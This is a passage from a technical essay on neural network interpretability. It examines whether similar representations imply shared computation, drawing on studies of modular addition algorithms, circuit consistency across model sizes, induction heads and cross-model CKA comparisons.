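In a network without nonlinear functions, a representation only loosely constrains the computation around it. Suppose the network has two layers and computes $y = W_2 W_1 x$, so that its hidden activation is $h = W_1 x$. For any invertible matrix $G$, replacing $W_1$ by $GW_1$ and $W_2$ by $W_2G^{-1}$ leaves the outputs unchanged. One can similarly rotate a residual stream without changing the predictions, but $G$, unlike a rotation, can change the geometry of the hidden activations. Conversely, changing only $W_2$ gives different outputs from identical hidden activations. According to *Convergence Without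 Understanding*, Braun and colleagues proved in 2025 that similarity of representation and similarity of function can be completely dissociated in deep linear networks, which are networks of this kind.

A steering test would usually detect a change to $W_2$, because the outputs would respond differently, but it can't detect differences in how the network computes $h$. If $W_1$ is the product of two earlier layers, it can be split between them in infinitely many ways, all of which produce the same $h$.

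Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) produced a similar mismatch in a nonlinear network in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*. They trained 20 small image classifiers on handwritten digits in the usual way, and 20 more with an extra objective that encouraged each neuron to specialise in one digit. Both groups were about 98.5% accurate. By CKA and two other common measures, the specialised networks were as similar to the ordinary ones as the ordinary ones were to each other. The average CKA was 0.976 for both comparisons.

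But the neurons inside the networks were organised differently. A measure that compares the arrangement of neurons instead of images fell from 0.958 to 0.502. The specialised networks also used less overlapping sets of neurons for different digits, and their accuracy on heavily blurred digits was slightly lower, at 28.2% instead of 31.8%. This difference in behaviour is small, and Bertram and colleagues had to add an objective to create it. The experiment shows that networks with high similarity scores can be organised differently, but not how often this happens in ordinary training.

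### Two ways to add

The best-known case of one task with apparently different algorithms is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers to add two numbers from 0 to 58 and give the remainder after division by 59. Many of these networks placed the numbers around circles. On a circle with frequency $k$, the number $n$ has the position

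$$E_n = (\cos wn,\; \sin wn), \qquad w = \frac{2\pi k}{59}$$

One algorithm, which the team calls Clock, adds the two angles. This requires multiplying coordinates of the two inputs, for example in

$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa \,\cos wb - \sin wa \,\sin wb$$

Attention can do such multiplications, because it multiplies information from one token by weights that depend on another. The logit for a possible answer $c$ is then

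$$Q_{\text{Clock}}(c) = \cos w(a+b-c)$$

which is highest when $c$ is the correct sum.

The other algorithm, Pizza, takes the point halfway between the two numbers, which lies inside the circle:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(E_a + E_b) = \cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\,\Bigl(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\; \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\Bigr)$$

The angle of this point is half of what the network needs, possibly turned by 180 degrees if the first factor is negative. Doubling the angle fixes both problems. A feed-forward block can double an angle roughly by using absolute values, because $|\cos x| - |\sin x| \approx \cos 2x$. The logit becomes

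$$Q_{\text{Pizza}}(c) = \Bigl|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\Bigr| \cos w(a+b-c)$$

On an ordinary 12-hour clock, each hour is 30 degrees. To add 10 and 3, Clock adds 300 and 90 degrees to get 390, which is the same as 30 degrees, or one o'clock. For Pizza, the halfway point is at 15 degrees, and doubling gives 30 degrees again. The algorithms agree on the answer but differ in how strongly they favour it:

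| Sum | Correct answer | Clock logit | Pizza logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 + 3 | 5 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 10 + 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 1 + 7 | 8 | 1 | 0 |

Pizza fails on 1 + 7 because 1 and 7 are opposite each other on the circle, so their midpoint is its centre. Networks compensate by using several circles with different frequencies, since numbers nearly opposite on one circle are usually closer together on another.

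To tell the algorithms apart, Zhong and colleagues checked whether the correct answer's logit depended on the distance between the inputs. In a network that gave all tokens equal attention, the logit did depend on distance, and the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the logits from each circle, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. In a network with ordinary attention, the logit depended much less on distance, as expected for the Clock algorithm. Both networks had circular embeddings, so comparing only the embeddings would have missed the difference.

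The team also varied the strength of attention and the width of the networks, from 32 to 512. Stronger attention favoured Clock, but wider networks switched from Pizza to Clock only at higher strengths. At some intermediate strengths, width alone could therefore determine which algorithm a network learned. The circles themselves appeared in only 34% of the one-layer transformers and 6 to 12% of those with two to four layers.

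### One algorithm or two?

Later work suggests that the two algorithms are less different than they seemed. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, examined the inputs to the feed-forward neurons, before the nonlinear function. In most networks, the input to a neuron was close to a sum of two waves:

$$N(a,b) = \cos(wa + \phi_a) + \cos(wb + \phi_b)$$

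If the two phases $\phi_a$ and $\phi_b$ are equal, the sum is

$$N(a,b) = 2\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\,\cos\Bigl(\frac{w(a+b)}{2} + \phi\Bigr)$$

This is twice a reading of Pizza's halfway point. A neuron in a true Clock network would instead receive a wave that depends only on $a+b$. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained hundreds of networks and found that the phases were nearly always equal or nearly equal, with both ordinary and equal attention. They also downloaded one of the networks that Zhong and colleagues had classified as Clock. Within a group of neurons with the same frequency, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variance, and the inputs formed the same disc as in a Pizza network.

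The exception was a type of network that receives the two numbers side by side instead of adding their embeddings. Its phases were independent, and its activations formed a torus, the surface of a doughnut, which needs four dimensions. Adding the coordinates for $a$ to those for $b$ turns the torus into the disc, so the team counts the torus and the disc as versions of one structure.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that Clock and Pizza networks implement the same algorithm. They base this largely on the similar shapes of the networks' activations, so they are inferring a shared computation from a shared representation, which is the step in doubt. The inference is safer here than in GPT-2, because the networks are tiny and most have only one nonlinear step between the disc and the logits. But Zhong and colleagues found a clear difference in how the logits depended on distance, so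 the networks may still differ in what they do after the disc.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) had already proposed a more abstract description that covers all of these networks. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Similarly, each frequency in a network narrows down the answer, and only the correct answer fits all the frequencies.

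One of the networks in *The Clock and the Pizza* used frequencies 3, 17 and 44. With frequency 3 alone, the Clock formula gives the correct answer a logit of 1 and the next number a logit of 0.95, so the two are hard to tell apart. With all three frequencies at equal strength, the logits are 3 and 0.69. McCracken and colleagues proved that the number of frequencies needed for a clear margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and the frequency counts they found in trained networks fitted this well.

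Whether two networks share an algorithm depends on how abstractly we describe the algorithm. McCracken and colleagues compare their description to a search method that programmers can implement with different data structures. A more abstract description fits more networks but predicts less about each one. For example, McCracken and colleagues' description doesn't predict which frequencies a network will use.

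The choice of frequencies also affects transfer. Waves of different frequencies are uncorrelated over the 59 numbers, so a linear map can't predict a circle of frequency 17 from one of frequency 3. Two networks could use the same algorithm on different circles, and a linear map still couldn't transfer any direction between them. A failed transfer therefore doesn't prove that two models compute differently.

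Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, found the same kind of variation in related tasks, such as combining two permutations of five objects. They distinguish strong universality, in which similarly trained models learn the same features and circuits, from weak universality, in which the models follow the same principles but differ in the details. There are several basic ways to represent permutations as matrices, and the networks appeared to work by multiplying such matrices. But across 50 random seeds, the networks differed in which of these representations they used and how many. Chughtai and colleagues took this as evidence for weak universality and against strong universality.

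Researchers dispute even the common principle. McCracken and colleagues report that another team examined networks trained on permutations under the same conditions and found a different algorithm, based on sorting the permutations into subsets. If experts can disagree about the algorithm of a network this small, showing that two language models share an algorithm will be much harder.

### Circuits in models of different sizes

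Researchers look for circuits, the small parts of a language model that are enough to perform a task. GPT-2 and GPT-2 Medium use largely the same circuit to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) extended this comparison to Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters and to three other simple tasks, such as choosing between "is" and "are".

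For each model and task, Tigges and colleagues searched for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance. In the "Mary and John" task, Pythia-160m works in the same three steps as GPT-2 small. It detects the repeated name, directs attention away from it and copies the other one. To score how much each step mattered in the larger models, they compared the damage from disrupting it with the damage from disrupting all the heads that could have played the same part. The scores were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step.

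So the steps from the small model matter in the larger ones too. But because the team started from the 160M model's circuit, a score of 50 or 70% doesn't rule out other mechanisms that only the larger models have. The 160M model also lacked one kind of head that detects repeated names in the larger models. In Pythia, as in GPT-2 Medium, the heads that lower the probability of names helped to suppress the wrong name. Larger models tended to use more components for all four tasks, with correlations of 0.6 to 0.9 between model size and circuit size.

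The algorithm could also stay the same within one model when the parts running it changed. A head in layer 4 of Pythia-160m began copying names after about 4 billion tokens of training and suddenly stopped at 30 billion, but the model kept solving the task the same way. Comparing two models head by head would therefore underestimate how much they have in common. Tigges and colleagues caution that harder tasks, which small models can't do, may allow a wider range of algorithms.

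Similar circuits can even appear in a different architecture. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) compared Pythia-160m with a Mamba model of similar size, which passes information along in a running state instead of using attention. The two models share a tokenizer and training data. The team trained SAEs on every layer of both and looked for each Pythia feature's closest match in Mamba. The average correlation was 0.74, only slightly below the 0.76 between two Pythia models trained from different random seeds.

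More than 30% of the Pythia features had a match with a correlation above 0.95, but these mostly responded to single tokens. More complex features typically had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. The two models may therefore be more alike in their low-level processing of text than in their higher-level processing, although the lower correlations could also arise because complex features are harder for an SAE to recover consistently.

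Wang and colleagues also traced how Mamba repeats a pattern from earlier in the text. In a transformer, one attention head marks each token with the token before it. When the current token has appeared before, a second head, called an induction head, can find what followed the earlier occurrence and predict the same continuation. Mamba's circuit has a similar structure, but a local filter writes the information about a token into the running state one position later. Both models find the earlier occurrence and copy what came next, but they differ in how they carry out these steps.

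### The same heads with different amounts of work

Induction heads are also the main example of inferring from small transformers to large ones. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied 34 transformers. In every model with more than one layer, induction heads formed early in training, just as the model became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. Removing these heads from small models greatly reduced that ability.

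For large models, Olsson and colleagues had mainly correlational evidence. They argued that because the measurements changed smoothly with size, the simplest explanation was that the mechanism stayed the same. They presented this as a hypothesis, but they were essentially inferring a common mechanism from a common role.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, found that the attention heads that matter most for in-context learning change as models grow. They studied induction heads and function-vector heads in twelve models, including all four sizes of GPT-2. Function-vector heads encode the task that a series of examples demonstrates. For example, after "hot: cold, big: small", they might encode the task of giving the opposite. All twelve models had both kinds of head, with little or no overlap between them.

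Yin and Steinhardt gave the models ten examples of a task, then removed either induction heads or function-vector heads by replacing their output with an average. They kept any heads that scored highly as both. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads did about as little damage as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads did much more. In the smallest model, Pythia-70m, the two kinds mattered about equally. Yin and Steinhardt consider the widening gap as models get larger to be evidence against strong universality.

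The two studies also measured different abilities. Olsson and colleagues measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads did matter more for this ability in their larger models. Induction heads can therefore be present in models of every size and still be important for one task but nearly irrelevant to another.

More recent evidence suggests that induction heads still matter for some tasks. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, in experiments with artificial token sequences, removing all induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance performance. A model with 3 billion parameters became much worse but stayed above chance. It may have had another way to do the task, or more heads that could partly take over. Some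 of the removed heads may also have worked as function-vector heads, an overlap that Yin and Steinhardt controlled for.

### Similar representations, different answers

Circuit studies cover only a few simple tasks. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) looked on a larger scale for a link between representation and reasoning. They gave 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness to 16 models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They recorded each model's activation at the last token of the problem, before it began to answer. For most of the analysis, they used the 14 smaller models and averaged CKA over all 91 pairs.

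Usama and Chang found that models were more alike on problems few of them solved than on problems many of them solved. We would expect the opposite if the models were alike because they had found the same good way to solve problems. CKA was 0.897 on the 201 problems that at most four models solved, and 0.830 on the 224 that at least ten solved. The gap was similar for the two largest models, with 70 and 72 billion parameters, and larger for four base models.

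CKA is unreliable with so few problems and such wide activations. Under the previous section's approximate noise formula, two unrelated models of width 2,048 would score about 0.91 on 201 problems and 0.90 on 224. The baseline for real activations is lower, but it could differ between hard and easy problems. Nearest-neighbour overlap, which has little of this bias, supports the finding. It is 0.645 on hard problems and 0.584 on easy ones.

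The pattern also varied widely between domains. It was clear in science and truthfulness, almost absent in common sense, and reversed in mathematics, where CKA was 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that mathematics allows few correct methods, so models that succeed have to work alike. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and models can learn different circuits for modular addition, which is a reason to doubt it.

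They also propose that models spread their attention more evenly on hard problems, which would make their activations less distinctive. In six models, the spread of attention was moderately correlated with difficulty (absolute values of 0.41 to 0.48). Longer problems could produce the same correlation, because attention has more tokens to spread over.

Usama and Chang found the largest difference between earlier and later layers. They divided each model at the first layer where a probe could predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. Average CKA was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it, and the drop exceeded 0.40 in 89 of the 91 pairs. They conclude that models encode problems in similar ways but differ in how they produce answers.

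This result is hard to reconcile with the average CKA of 0.917 for "deep layers" in the same paper. The two analyses may have used different layers or pairings, but a drop to 0.274 should have been visible in both. Untrained models also had higher CKA than trained ones, so high similarity in the earlier layers could come partly from the architecture rather than from a learned way of reading problems.

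The last experiment tested whether the models use the information they share. Usama and Chang trained probes to predict whether one model would answer correctly, then applied them to the other models. The probes were right 66% of the time, while always giving the more common answer would be right 62.9% of the time. The paper doesn't explain how a probe could be applied to a model of a different width.

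Removing the directions that best predicted correctness from each model's activations changed only 1.5% of the answers, but this figure comes from just the five problems that all 14 models had solved. On the larger set of problems that at least ten models had solved, removing the directions changed an average of 5.5% of the answers in the eight models tested.

Usama and Chang infer that models share information about correctness without using it. But even if the models did use it, removing a direction that barely predicts correctness would probably have little effect. Correctness is also an odd choice for this test, because to answer a science question, a model needs information about the science, not about whether its answer will be right. Removing a direction for the relevant scientific concept would be a fairer test of whether the models use what they share.

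### What the models may have in common

A weaker claim is that models process their input in similar ways and differ more in what they do afterwards. The drop in CKA in later layers supports this, as do the simple features that matched closely between Pythia and Mamba. The GPT-2 family is a possible exception, because Roeder and colleagues found the last layers of its four models more alike than earlier ones. These models share a tokenizer and training text, unlike the ones Usama and Chang compared, and the two studies used different measures of similarity. Similar final vectors could also come from different computations.

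The circuit studies suggest that transformers of different sizes trained on similar text tend to develop the same kinds of attention heads and, on simple tasks, combine them in similar ways. The number of heads that take part and the contribution of each kind vary with model size. This is a form of weak universality. The evidence for it comes from disrupting parts of the models, not from transferring directions between them.

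Researchers could combine the two kinds of experiment for sentiment. They could find the heads that make "fail" positive in "You never fail" in both GPT-2 and GPT-2 Medium, then check whether the heads in Medium write along the direction carried over from GPT-2. They could also test both circuits on rarer phrases, such as "You hardly ever fail". If the same kinds of heads made "fail" positive in both models and failed on the same phrases, that would be much better evidence of a common computation than successful steering.
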